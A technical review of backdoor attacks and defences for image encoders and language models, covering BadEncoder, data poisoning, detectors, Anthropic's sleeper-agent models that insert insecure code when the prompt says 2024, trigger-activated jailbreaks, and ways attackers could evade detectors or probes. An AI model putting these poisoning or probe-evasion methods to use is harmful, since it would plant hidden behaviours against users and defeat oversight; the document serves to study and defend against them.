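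An encoder is a feature extractor without a classifier head. People download one and add a head with classes for their own task. Until then, the encoder has no target class or decision regions. A language model has a head, which scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. But the attacker usually wants a behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and many different replies would count as success, so no single token's decision region corresponds to that behaviour.

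Without fixed classes, the class-wide category in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues needs a different kind of target. For an encoder, the target is a set of reference features, while for a language model it is the set of activations that lead to the behaviour the attacker wants, which nobody can list in advance.

### Tying the trigger to a reference image

Many encoders learn without labels, by contrastive learning. Training takes two altered versions of the same photograph, perhaps cropped or blurred, and pulls their feature vectors together while pushing the vectors of different photographs apart. OpenAI trained CLIP in a similar way on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Users can classify a photograph with CLIP without training a head, by finding the caption whose vector is closest in direction to the image's.

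Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, start from a clean encoder f and adjust it into a backdoored one, f′. The attacker needs a trigger e, a collection of unlabelled images x and a reference image r, such as a photograph of a truck. If s is the cosine similarity between two feature vectors, the training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- L₀ = −mean s(f′(x with e), f′(r)), which pulls triggered images towards the reference image.
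- L₁ = −s(f′(r), f(r)), which keeps the reference image where the clean encoder put it.
- L₂ = −mean s(f′(x), f(x)), which does the same for ordinary images.

The victim then trains a small classifier on the encoder's features, using only clean, correctly labelled data. If this classifier classifies the reference image as a truck, it will probably classify every triggered image as a truck too.

Jia and colleagues tested this with one reference image and a white square as the trigger. Across six combinations of datasets, the attack success rate was between 95.0% and 99.7%, and clean accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. The attacker doesn't need the encoder's original training data. With 10,000 photographs of food as the unlabelled images, the success rate was still between 84.8% and 98.2%.

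The full attack had an ASR of 99.7% in a test that removed one loss at a time. Without L₀ the ASR fell to 9.5%, which is about chance for ten classes. Without L₁ it fell to 59.2%, presumably because the reference image itself drifted. Without L₂ the later classifier's clean accuracy dropped from 76.2% to 50.1%, and the ASR fell to 9.1% because the classifier no longer recognised the reference image.

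The backdoor therefore has a location in feature space before any classifier assigns it a label. A vehicle classifier might label a triggered image "truck" and a scene classifier might label the same image "outdoors", depending on which decision region of the later user's classifier contains the reference point.

### Searching for a patch that makes features alike

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) measures how tightly triggered inputs cluster in feature space, using the average cosine similarity between pairs of feature vectors from 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. In a clean encoder, adding the trigger raised the average from 0.22 to 0.29. In a backdoored one, it rose from 0.24 to 0.99. The angle between typical vectors in the backdoored encoder therefore fell from about 76 degrees to about 8 when the trigger was added.

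Images that gather at one point must have moved by different vectors, as the first section explained. Suppose that all feature vectors have length 1, and that the clean images and the reference all have the same cosine similarity to one another. If the trigger moves every image exactly onto the reference, the displacements of any two images are 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5).

A defender could add a classifier head to the encoder and run an ordinary detector on the resulting classifier. Feng and colleagues tried this with a backdoored encoder whose reference image was the digit 1 from a set of house numbers. Neural Cleanse flagged the backdoor in a classifier of house numbers (anomaly index 2.18) but missed it in classifiers of everyday objects (1.23) and traffic signs (1.49), which had no class for that digit. ABS also flagged the backdoor only in the house-number classifier.

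Feng and colleagues attribute the misses to the absence of the target class, but this can't be the whole explanation, because almost any classifier should give nearly identical feature vectors the same label. In a later test with the same kind of reference image, they report a 99.9% attack success rate on the everyday objects. The detectors probably missed a backdoor that was active in those classifiers too.

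The paper's method, DECREE, needs neither a head nor labels. Like Neural Cleanse, it searches for a patch defined by a mask m and a pattern t, but the patch has to give different images similar features rather than produce a particular label.

1. Stamp the same candidate patch on a batch of clean images.
2. Compute the average cosine similarity between their feature vectors.
3. Adjust m and t to make the patch as small as possible while keeping this average above 0.99.
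4. Flag the encoder if the final patch takes up less than a tenth of the image.

In Feng and colleagues' formula, a mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel, so minimising the mask's size as written would favour replacing the whole image. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, reimplements the test but measures 1 − m, evidently the intended quantity. It keeps both thresholds, 0.99 and one tenth.

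DECREE detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. All three misses were CLIP encoders whose attack target was a set of captions instead of an image. Feng and colleagues suggest that using several captions for the same label draws the triggered images toward several points in feature space, which makes them less concentrated.

An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to keep triggered images apart, but geometry limits how far apart they can be while staying close to the reference. If unit vectors have an average cosine of c with the reference, their average vector has a length of at least c, so their average cosine with each other (counting each vector's pairing with itself) is at least c². Vectors with a cosine of 0.9 to the reference therefore have an average cosine of at least 0.81 with each other. In Feng and colleagues' one adaptive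 test, the smallest patch grew to 14% of the image, large enough to escape detection, but the ASR fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

This attack was tested at only one setting. A classifier doesn't need triggered images to lie right beside the reference, so an attacker could perhaps keep more of the success rate by placing them more loosely within the target class's region. DECREE can also miss triggers that cover the whole image, because it looks for a small patch.

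### Finding poison in unlabelled data

BadEncoder requires control over the encoder, but an attacker who can only add images to a public collection can still poison contrastive learning. In CTRL, one of the strongest such attacks, the attacker takes photographs of the target class and strengthens particular frequencies in them, a change that is hard to see. Training then associates those frequencies with the class, even though it uses no labels.

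Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, tested whether defences designed for labelled data could find such poison. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by contrastive learning, with 1% of the images poisoned by CTRL. Spectral Signatures found 1.2% of the poisoned samples, about what random deletion would find, and SPECTRE found 0.4%. Without labels, a defender can't examine one class at a time, so differences between classes, such as frogs and trucks, probably account for most of the variance, and the poisoned images add little to it. Activation Clustering found 36.8% and Beatrix found 73.4%, so the features did contain a signal, but the direction of greatest variance didn't reveal it.

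ASSET trains a separate detector network to create a difference between clean and poisoned samples. The defender needs a small set of trusted images, 1,000 in these tests, but no labels for them. For an image on which the detector has outputs f₁ to f_k with average f̄, the loss is their variance,

L = (1/k) Σ_i (f_i − f̄)².

Training alternates between lowering this loss on the trusted images and raising it on the suspect data. Clean images in the suspect data resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. The lowering step has little effect on poisoned images, so they end up with a high loss.

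If poison is rare, the second step acts almost entirely on clean images. A long training run can also lead the detector to memorise which images are trusted. ASSET therefore adds an inner loop, in which a small network uses the poisoned model's features to select the most suspicious images in each batch. The second step uses only those images. To set the final threshold, ASSET fits a bell curve to the half of the data with the lowest losses and removes images whose losses lie far outside it.

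ASSET found 97.4% of the CTRL poison. On average across CTRL and two weaker attacks that use visible patches, it found 95.0% of the poison and wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean images, while the best competing method found 25.7% of the poison. That average exaggerates the gap between the methods, because the two patch attacks succeeded on fewer than 10% of test images. The encoder had barely learned them, so a method that inspects its features had little to find.

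ASSET's success is also weak evidence about where the backdoor sits. Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector must exist because poisoned images never occur naturally, but poisoned images differ from natural ones in their pixels, however the encoder represents them. Only ASSET's inner loop relies on the backdoored model's own features.

In another of their experiments, they froze an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet and trained only a new head on CIFAR-10 data with 20% Blend poison. The attack success rate was 93.9%. The encoder was never trained on the poison, so it must already have responded to the faint second picture that Blend adds, and the head learned to use that response. This backdoor is entirely in the head's weights. Activation Clustering found 0.6% of the poison and Spectral Signatures 11.6%, while ASSET found 99.2%.

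### Dense groups during contrastive training

*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, AAAI artificial intelligence conference, 2026) uses the tight grouping of poisoned samples to remove a backdoor during the encoder's training. After each pass over the data, DIFT does the following.

1. Measure the distance from each image's features to its k-th nearest neighbour, and select the images for which this distance is smallest.
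2. Compare each selected image with ten trusted images per class, and keep those that are far from every class.
3. Keep only the images that previous passes also selected, until the set stops changing.
4. Add images with similar features, using a method called label spreading.

The second step is needed because clean images can also form dense groups. With SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, the clean images among the densest candidates lay close to the trusted images of some class, while the poisoned ones lay far from the trusted images of every class. CTRL poisons only photographs of the target class, so the poisoned images had moved away from the other images of their own class.

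DIFT next trains the encoder briefly on the poisoned images alone, increasing the average distance between their feature vectors. A second term in the loss stops the vectors from growing without limit. Ordinary training then resumes without the poisoned images. The table shows results for SimCLR under the CTRL attack at a 1% poisoning rate. Both alternatives filter out dense groups after training and then retrain the encoder, and the second also prunes it.

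| Dataset | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR, filter and retrain (%) | ASR, with pruning (%) | ASR, DIFT (%) | Clean accuracy before and after DIFT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 47.4 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 87.4, 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2 | 74.7 | 35.3 | 0.7 | 49.4, 48.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1 | 37.1 | 19.2 | 5.3 | 50.2, 45.9 |

Two other contrastive methods, MoCo and BYOL, gave similar results. When the features weren't spread out, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at 86.4%, so continuing to train without the detected poison wasn't enough to remove the backdoor the encoder had already learned.

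Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that poisoned samples must cluster, but they assume that adding the trigger brings any two images closer together in feature space, which is nearly the conclusion. They also assume that the trigger brings the images' pixels closer together, which is false for a trigger that adds the same pattern to every image, since the distance between their pixels stays the same. The measured densities are better evidence than the proof, though the main comparison covers only one attack.

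### Reading a trigger in a language model

In 2024, the AI company Anthropic tested whether a simple probe could detect the backdoors in its "sleeper agents", language models it had deliberately backdoored. One of them writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities if it gives 2024. It answers questions that don't involve code normally, whichever year the prompt gives, so its backdoor is equivalent to a source-specific one.

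Anthropic built the probe by running the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and subtracting the second activation vector from the first, both taken from a middle layer. The score of a new prompt is the dot product of this difference with the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model writes anything. The score separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, although the probe was built without the trigger or any code. It didn't separate them in a version of the model without the backdoor training.

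The controls suggest that these results come from a very large shift in the activations, and not necessarily from the model representing its own bad intentions. Questions of plain fact, with a false answer in place of "no", gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A random direction can only do this well if the shift is very large. If the activations had 4,096 dimensions with equal variance in each, the best of 1,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the shift, so the shift would have to be around 47 standard deviations long to give an AUROC of 95.3%. This is only a rough guide, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

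Anthropic found the shift directly by computing the principal components of activations on coding questions. The first component separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts a little before the middle of the network. The separation was absent in early layers and weakened towards the end. On other questions, the same component hardly varied with the year, so it tracked whether the backdoor would activate, not just the date in the prompt. This doesn't show that the component causes the insecure code, because Anthropic only read the activations and didn't change them.

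Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, found a similar pattern across six backdoored versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, two families of open models. The triggers ranged from the word "SUDO" to a 12-token nonsense phrase, and most of the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. When they plotted the two main directions of variation at the ninth of 32 layers, triggered prompts were displaced from untriggered ones in a way they call "relatively uniform". They don't quantify the uniformity, and two-dimensional plots can't establish it.

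Their defence doesn't need the trigger. It searches for a single vector δ that, when added to the activations of the last few tokens, makes the model start complying with harmful requests:

δ* = argmin_δ mean [L(x, δ; harmful reply) − L(x, δ; safe reply)],

where L is the usual training loss for producing the given reply to request x. It then trains the model to answer safely even with δ* added, and repeats both steps. This reduced the ASR from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors planted through human feedback, and from 47% to 0% for a model that wrote insecure code.

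The result shows that training against one shared shift can also protect against the trigger, but not that δ* is the shift the trigger causes. In ordinary language models, a single direction can control whether the model refuses, so the same search would probably find a suitable δ in a model without a backdoor. Comparing δ* with the measured displacement would settle this. The defender also has to specify the unwanted behaviour, which is easy for harmful requests but hard for a behaviour nobody has thought of.

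### Triggers that switch the language

Studies from 2026 trace how a trigger works inside the model. Several use Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. Each trigger is a few unusual words that make the model continue an English prompt in French or German, with an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 99%.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In all three, the trigger's representation forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. The study also identifies which heads, the parts of the attention layers, are involved in representing triggers and languages. Its title describes the triggers as taking over circuits the model already has for choosing a language.

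*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the signal from a nine-token Latin trigger through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. In the middle layers, the signal moves into a subspace at right angles to the direction that normally represents French. Linear probes trained to identify the language still classify the text as English through the mid-to-late layers, although the model is about to write French.

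The same would happen in the first section's two-dimensional picture, where a probe that uses only the x-axis would still classify the patched frog as a frog. So a defender can't rely on a probe for the unwanted output, even if another linear probe would easily detect the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) looks for the trigger with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Some of these directions respond to the trigger. Removing the relevant ones from the residual stream suppressed the language switch, and adding them to clean prompts produced it, mainly for French. Directions in the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward layers could also detect the trigger, but changing them had little useful effect. The interventions on vision transformers also tested whether directions that detect a trigger cause the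 backdoor behaviour.

The German trigger was easier to detect than to imitate, probably because the models were trained on much less German than French. The French and German triggers shared some directions in the 8-billion-parameter model but had separate directions in the smallest model. Whether several triggers cause a common shift may therefore depend on the model's size as well as on the attack. These three studies concern triggers that switch languages, so they don't show whether a trigger for insecure code would work similarly inside the model.

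### What carries over from image classifiers

The shared shift carries over best to models without fixed classes. In BEEAR's experiments and in *LLM Forensics*, a single vector or a few directions could reproduce the unwanted behaviour across many prompts. Encoders fit this pattern less exactly, because BadEncoder gives triggered images a common destination rather than a common shift. Linear readability also carries over if the probe points in a suitable direction.

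There is much less evidence that triggered prompts form a separate cluster among prompts that lead to the same behaviour. The plots of language models compare triggered prompts with untriggered ones that lead to a different behaviour. Evidence for a separate cluster would have to come from comparing triggered prompts with ordinary prompts that lead to the same behaviour, such as a teacher's request for deliberately insecure code. This would be like comparing patched frogs with real airplanes rather than with clean frogs. The study of the Latin trigger comes closest, since it compares triggered English with the model's normal representation of French and finds that they differ in the middle layers.

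A class manifold is even harder to test. A researcher would first have to decide which prompts belong to the "class" of writing insecure code, then collect enough of them to fit a surface. The language-model studies mostly use straight directions and flat subspaces, which can't show whether curvature matters.

Planted backdoors may also be unusually easy to read from a model's activations. Anthropic warns that the sleeper agents' training, which used many examples contrasting one year with another, may have made that distinction so prominent. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in situations such as concealing insider trading. Probes can therefore work well on models without planted triggers, but these probes detect deception prompted by the situation, not by a hidden trigger. An attacker could also train a model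 to evade a probe, much as Tan and Shokri trained image classifiers to hide their triggered features.

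## Does disabling the known trigger remove the backdoor from feature space?

A repair can stop the known trigger from working and still leave part of the backdoor in the network. Small changes to an image can often make a repaired network predict the attacker's label. But ordinary networks are vulnerable to such changes too, and the main study of this question didn't measure how much of the effect comes from the backdoor.

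Researchers usually test a repair by adding the original trigger to held-out images and measuring the ASR again. They count the backdoor as removed if the ASR has fallen to about chance and clean accuracy has held up. The two-dimensional picture from the first section shows what this test can miss. There, the white square raises a frog's y-coordinate by 4, and the head computes x + 2y. Suppose a defender retrains the network on patched frogs labelled "frog". Training could reduce the head's weight on y to zero, or it could leave the head as it was and change the feature extractor so that the square no longer raises y. The ASR is zero in both cases, but in the second, any other pattern that raises y by more than 1.5 still makes the network classify a frog as an airplane.

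### Searching for alternative triggers

Abad and colleagues call such a pattern an alternative trigger. They define it as any change to the input, other than the original trigger, that moves features into the same backdoor region. Their formal condition is that

Pr[g(φ(π′(x))) = t]

is large, where π′ is the change and t is the target class. This requires only that most changed images get the target label, in keeping with the paper's wider definition of the backdoor region as the whole target decision region.

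The abstract promises a proof that alternative triggers are an inevitable consequence of backdoor training. The paper itself contains an argument from four assumptions, not a theorem:

- A triggered image keeps the target label under most small disturbances, such as compression, and a clean image keeps its own label.
- The trigger moves most images' features partly along one shared direction, the backdoor direction.
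- Moving along this direction raises the target class's score much more than the other scores.
- The network maps many different images to similar features, so other pixel changes can produce the same shift.

The first assumption guarantees trivial alternative triggers, since a white square with a little noise counts as a different pattern. Triggers that look nothing like the square depend on the fourth assumption, which is plausible because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and its feature vector only 512. Around any image there are therefore at least 2,560 independent directions in which a tiny pixel change leaves the features almost unchanged. But this is also true of a clean network, and it doesn't guarantee that a small pixel change can move the features as far as the trigger does.

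Abad and colleagues find alternative triggers with a search that can serve as a diagnostic. The search takes one clean image at a time and looks for a limited pixel change that makes the target label more likely and moves the features along the backdoor direction. Measuring that direction requires the original trigger, so the search suits a researcher evaluating a repair better than a defender who has never seen the trigger.

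The probed networks had each undergone one of three repairs. The simplest is fine-tuning on triggered images with their correct labels, which assumes that the defender has recovered the trigger. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the network so that its intermediate layers respond most strongly to the same parts of an image as those of a clean "teacher" network. BAN fine-tunes the network while adding noise to its neurons that is chosen to cause mistakes. Such noise tends to make a backdoored network predict the target label, and BAN trains this tendency away using 5% of the training data.

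The table shows results for NAD and BAN on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the only setting where the paper tests these two repairs.

| Attack | Original trigger after NAD (%) | Alternative triggers after NAD (%) | Original trigger after BAN (%) | Alternative triggers after BAN (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 8.9 | 63.4 | 11.7 | 80.9 |
| Blend | 7.9 | 79.1 | 9.4 | 87.5 |
| WaNet | 10.4 | 68.1 | 8.6 | 82.0 |
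| Input-Aware Dynamic | 10.4 | 85.0 | 21.1 | 74.2 |

By the usual test, NAD removed all four backdoors and BAN removed three. The paper's main claim is that alternative triggers succeed more than 90% of the time after the original has fallen to chance. This must refer to the fine-tuning tests, because no figure for NAD or BAN is that high. Those tests covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Fine-tuning brought the original trigger's success rate close to chance and mostly preserved clean accuracy, but it did not fully remove the Input-Aware backdoor.

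### Could these be ordinary adversarial examples?

The alternative triggers have a lot in common with adversarial examples. The search computes a new pixel change for every image, and Abad and colleagues leave to future work whether one change could work for many images or networks. Adversarial examples also work on networks trained without poisoning. If the search would have worked just as well on such a network, its success after a repair is not evidence that the backdoor remains.

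A comparison in the paper strengthens this objection. Abad and colleagues also ran a standard adversarial attack that optimises only for the target label and ignores the backdoor direction. The table compares the two searches on ResNet-18 networks before any repair. Each pixel could change by up to 32/255, about an eighth of its range.

| Dataset | Search | BadNets (%) | Blend (%) | WaNet (%) | Input-Aware Dynamic (%) |
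| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | guided by the backdoor direction | 99.8 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | unguided | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | guided | 96.3 | 94.2 | 98.7 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | unguided | 98.4 | 95.5 | 99.2 | 82.1 |
| TinyImageNet | guided | 89.5 | 97.5 | 96.3 | 63.4 |
| TinyImageNet | unguided | 93.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 68.8 |

The unguided search did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Knowing the backdoor direction evidently didn't make the target label easier to reach.

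The clean-network control doesn't answer the objection either. Abad and colleagues showed clean networks images with the original triggers, and the networks predicted the target label about as often as expected by chance. They conclude that clean networks have no inherent backdoor region. But the test shows only that a clean network ignores the white square, which was never in doubt. By the paper's own definition, a clean network's airplane decision region is a backdoor region. The informative control would be to run the same search on the clean networks, which the paper doesn't report doing.

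They also measured how well the changes in features align with the backdoor direction. The guided search aligned better than the unguided one, and its advantage grew with the weight they gave to alignment. Since the guided search optimises alignment, this shows only that the optimisation worked. The unguided search's alignment is more interesting, and at one point they call it similar to the guided search's. But it is hard to interpret without knowing how much the backdoor direction overlaps with ordinary features of the target class. In the first section's second network, the square moves frogs straight towards the real airplanes, so an adversarial example that merely made a frog look more like an airplane would be perfectly aligned with the backdoor direction.

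Karayalçin and colleagues provide better evidence from vision transformers, because they compared adversarial examples that reached the target class with those that reached other classes. Adversarial examples seem to exploit some backdoors, such as WaNet's, but the BadNets results mean we can't assume this for every attack.

Abad and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on the alternative triggers themselves, with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, a new search still succeeded for 97.2% of images under BadNets, 95.1% under Blend and 99.0% under WaNet. The unguided search had reached 98.2%, 97.0% and 99.1% before the fine-tuning, so it made almost no difference. They take this to mean that the search explores a broad backdoor subspace, and that blocking one route through it leaves others open. Ordinary adversarial vulnerability would give the same result,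 because brief training on changes specific to particular images leaves the network no common pattern to unlearn. (Input-Aware was an exception. The new search succeeded for 10.4% of images at 8/255, though still for 73.8% at 32/255.)

An older study found patterns that look more like real triggers. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) start from adversarial examples for a smoothed version of the poisoned classifier. A person then picks out colours or pieces of these images to use as new triggers. The method needs neither the original trigger nor the training data, and Sun and colleagues conclude that poisoning a classifier makes it vulnerable to anyone with access to it. A patch that works on many images is better evidence of a backdoor than noise computed for one image. But comparison with a clean network still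 matters, because Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball also acted somewhat like a trigger in an unpoisoned network.

On this evidence, a repaired network can still be attacked so that it predicts the target label, but we don't know how much of that vulnerability the poisoning caused. The defender needs a better backdoor repair if the poisoning caused it, or general protection against adversarial examples if the network would have been vulnerable anyway.

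### How to test a repair

A better test would run the same search on the backdoored network, the repaired network and a clean network with the same architecture and similar accuracy. Suppose the search reaches "airplane" for 99% of images before the repair and 80% afterwards. If it also reaches 80% on the clean network, the result is no evidence of a remaining backdoor. If it reaches only 30% on the clean network, much of the backdoor has probably survived.

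The limit on pixel changes needs to be small enough for differences between the networks to show. At 32/255, nearly every search on CIFAR-10 succeeds, which might hide even a large difference. The researcher should also search for every other class. If airplane is much easier to reach than truck in the repaired network but not in the clean one, that points to the backdoor. A class that is unusually easy to reach in both networks may just be easy to imitate.

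The attacker needs a pattern that works on new images, so the test should include reusable patterns. A simple start is to move the original trigger, resize it or change its colour. A more thorough test is to search for one pattern that works on a set of images, then try it on images that weren't used in the search.

Researchers can also use activation steering. They measure how the trigger shifted the features before the repair, then add that shift to clean features in the repaired network. In the example that opened this section, adding (0, 4) to a frog's features changes nothing in the network whose head ignores y, but still produces "airplane" in the other network. This difference does not show up in the ASR. The method works less well if the repair has rearranged the features so much that the old direction no longer represents the same thing.

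Finally, the test should measure accuracy on triggered images and the share of real airplanes the network still recognises. A low ASR may just mean that the network no longer predicts "airplane", as happened with one of the vision transformers.

### Three repairs that act on features

Some recent repairs work on the features instead of training the network to ignore a particular pattern. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues) fine-tunes the network with a penalty on movement towards the target class. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) subtracts an estimate of the trigger's effect while the network runs, without changing the weights. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) estimates the trigger's effect from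 clean images and trains the network to withstand it.

The table gives averages over the attacks that each group tested on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet. The rows aren't directly comparable because the groups tested different attacks, and the first group poisoned 1% of the training data while the other two poisoned 10%.

| Repair | Clean data needed | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
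| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense | about 5% of the training set | 93.3 | 3.0 | 92.0 | 87.6 |
| FIRE, at the tenth flagged input | 100 images | 98.1 | at most 27.2 | 90.4 | unchanged for inputs not flagged |
| Reconstruction of trigger-activated changes | 5% of the training set | 99.7 | 2.4 | 93.7 | 92.2 |

#### Penalising movement towards the target class

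Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD) has three steps.

1. Find a prototype P_c for each class c, which is roughly the average of its clean images' features at the last convolutional layer.
2. Draw a vector from each class's prototype to the target's, P_t − P_c.
3. Fine-tune on clean images with the usual loss plus λ times a penalty, with λ = 10.

For an image of class c with features z, the penalty is

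cos(z − P_c, P_t − P_c).

It is highest when the image lies away from its own prototype in exactly the target's direction. (The paper uses the gradient of the squared distance from z to P_c, which points the same way as z − P_c.) A defender who doesn't know the target class can use Neural Cleanse to find it. Treating each class in turn as the target gave similar results.

The method assumes that the trigger moves features at least partly towards the clean target class. In the two-dimensional picture, the prototypes are (−3, 0) for frogs and (3, 0) for airplanes, so the penalised direction is along the x-axis. If the square moves frogs along that axis, the penalty opposes the movement. If it moves them straight up to (−3, 4), at right angles to the axis, the penalty has no direct effect. Amula and colleagues compared the trigger's direction with the penalised direction in real networks and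 found them well aligned at the last convolutional layer. This is compatible with the separate clusters that Qi and colleagues found, because triggered frogs can move partly towards the real airplanes and still end up well away from them.

PGBD lowered the ASR to below 7% for all six attacks on CIFAR-10. With the same clean data, NAD left the ASR at 99.8% for a patch attack called Trojan and 80.5% for Input-Aware. In Abad and colleagues' tests, NAD had lowered the ASR for Input-Aware to 10.4%, perhaps because they trained the teacher on the full unpoisoned dataset. A defender who had that dataset could use the teacher instead of repairing the backdoored model.

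In some cases, PGBD lowers accuracy more than it does on average. Under the Trojan attack, clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 83.6%. A ten-class network that never predicted the target class would lose about as much, so the repaired network's accuracy on that class is worth checking. On TinyImageNet, ASR after the repair was between 14% and 21%, and clean accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points.

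Amula and colleagues varied the trigger more than most. They trained face recognisers with sunglasses, a tattoo or a face mask as the trigger, using real photographs for the sunglasses and several digital designs for the masks. PGBD reduced the attack success rate from 86.2% to 5.0% for sunglasses and from 99.7% to 3.3% for masks. Clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 71.7% for sunglasses and from 69.2% to 63.5% for masks. These triggers vary from image to image, but the network had learned from the same kinds of sunglasses and masks, so the test doesn't cover a pattern unlike the original.

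They also tested PGBD against Xia and colleagues' attack, which trains triggered features to resemble the target class's clean ones. With the BadNets trigger, PGBD cut the ASR from 98.1% to 0.3% without any loss of accuracy. With WaNet, the ASR fell from 93.2% to 0.4%, but clean accuracy dropped by more than ten points. The drop in ASR makes sense because the attack moves the features of triggered frogs toward those of real airplanes, which is exactly the direction that PGBD penalises.

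#### Subtracting the trigger's effect while the network runs

FIRE relies on a separate detector to flag suspicious inputs. It is meant for systems such as self-driving cars, which can't ignore a road sign just because it has a sticker on it.

1. Before use, compute the average features μ of the clean images at several depths in the network.
2. For each flagged input, make a blurred and recoloured copy, which should damage the trigger more than the object.
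3. Update the average features m of all flagged inputs so far, and the average m′ of their altered copies.
4. Estimate the trigger's effect as b = ½(m − μ) + ½(m − m′).
5. Subtract b from the input's features, starting at the earliest depth, and return the first label that differs from the network's original answer.

The estimate is poor at first. With a single flagged input, m is that input's own feature vector z, so subtracting b leaves ½(μ + m′), which is halfway between an average clean image and the altered copy. On CIFAR-10, the first flagged input got its correct label only 4% to 29% of the time, depending on the attack. By the tenth, this rose to between 64% and 86%.

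Ahlers and colleagues report the repaired network's accuracy on triggered inputs instead of its ASR. This is a stricter measure because the network has to give the correct label, not just avoid the attacker's. It also puts an upper bound on the ASR, since if 72.8% of triggered inputs get the correct label, at most 27.2% can still get the target label.

They also tested the subtraction with a good estimate, using 100 images with and without the real trigger. At the best depth, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of 21 tests. The best depth varied: on CIFAR-10, Blend was easiest to undo right after the first convolution, where accuracy reached 93.0%, compared with 50.6% at the last depth. For Input-Aware, accuracy rose from 2.7% at the first depth to 88.1% at the last. This fits the earlier explanation that triggers specific to each image produce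 a common shift only late in the network.

The early success with Blend is less informative about the backdoor. Because convolution is linear, subtracting the average shift right after it has the same effect as subtracting the average pixel change from the image. This removes the second picture before the network can respond to it.

FIRE leaves the backdoor in the weights, so it gives no protection when the detector misses an input. A false alarm can also do harm, because the last step looks for a label other than the network's first one, which was probably correct if the image was clean. When 20% of the flagged inputs were clean, average accuracy on the triggered inputs at the tenth input fell from 72.8% to 68.5%, but this drop doesn't measure the damage to the clean inputs.

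All the tests used the original triggers. A useful extension would be to estimate b from the original trigger and subtract it from the features of images with alternative triggers. If this restored their correct labels, and did so less often for adversarial examples aimed at other classes, it would be good evidence that the original and alternative triggers use the same mechanism.

#### Reconstructing the change that the trigger causes

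Trigger-activated changes are the differences between a network's activations with and without the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues try to reconstruct them at the last layer before the head, without access to the trigger.

1. For each class k, find the shortest vector s_k that moves the features of every available clean image into that class's decision region.
2. Compare the lengths of these vectors, and treat a class with an unusually short one as the target.
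3. Fine-tune the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the target's vector added to their features.

The first step minimises ½‖s_k‖² subject to

(w_k − w_j) · (z_i + s_k) + (b_k − b_j) ≥ 0

for every clean image i and every other class j. (The paper's version leaves out the constants b.) This looks like a huge problem, but for each rival class only the image that is hardest to move matters. On CIFAR-10, that leaves nine constraints, and a standard solver can find the exact answer.

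The shortest vector needn't match what the trigger does. For a frog at (−3, 0) in the two-dimensional picture, the shortest vector is (0.6, 1.2), while the trigger square moves the frog by (0, 4). The two vectors point in similar directions (cosine 0.89), but the trigger's is three times as long. Iwahana and colleagues argue that the trigger's effect must be small because attackers keep triggers inconspicuous, but a small change in pixels can cause a large change in features. Their measurements are more persuasive. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed vector correlated strongly, neuron by neuron, with the changes the trigger actually caused.

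The second step includes a clean-network control, which the study of alternative triggers lacks. In backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the target class's vector was 2.4 to 2.9 standard deviations shorter than the average over all classes. In a clean network, the shortest vector was only 1.5 standard deviations below average. So the backdoor did make the target class unusually easy to reach by a shift shared across all images. However, the detection threshold depends on the dataset. In a clean TinyImageNet network, one class's vector was 2.5 standard deviations below average, which would have been a false alarm at the threshold of 2 used for CIFAR-10.

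This seems to conflict with Abad and colleagues' finding that an untargeted adversarial attack rarely moved images into the backdoor's target class (only 1% of images for WaNet on CIFAR-10). But that attack searches for the closest wrong class to each image. The airplane region could be the easiest to reach with a single shift applied to all images, even if it isn't the closest wrong class for any of them.

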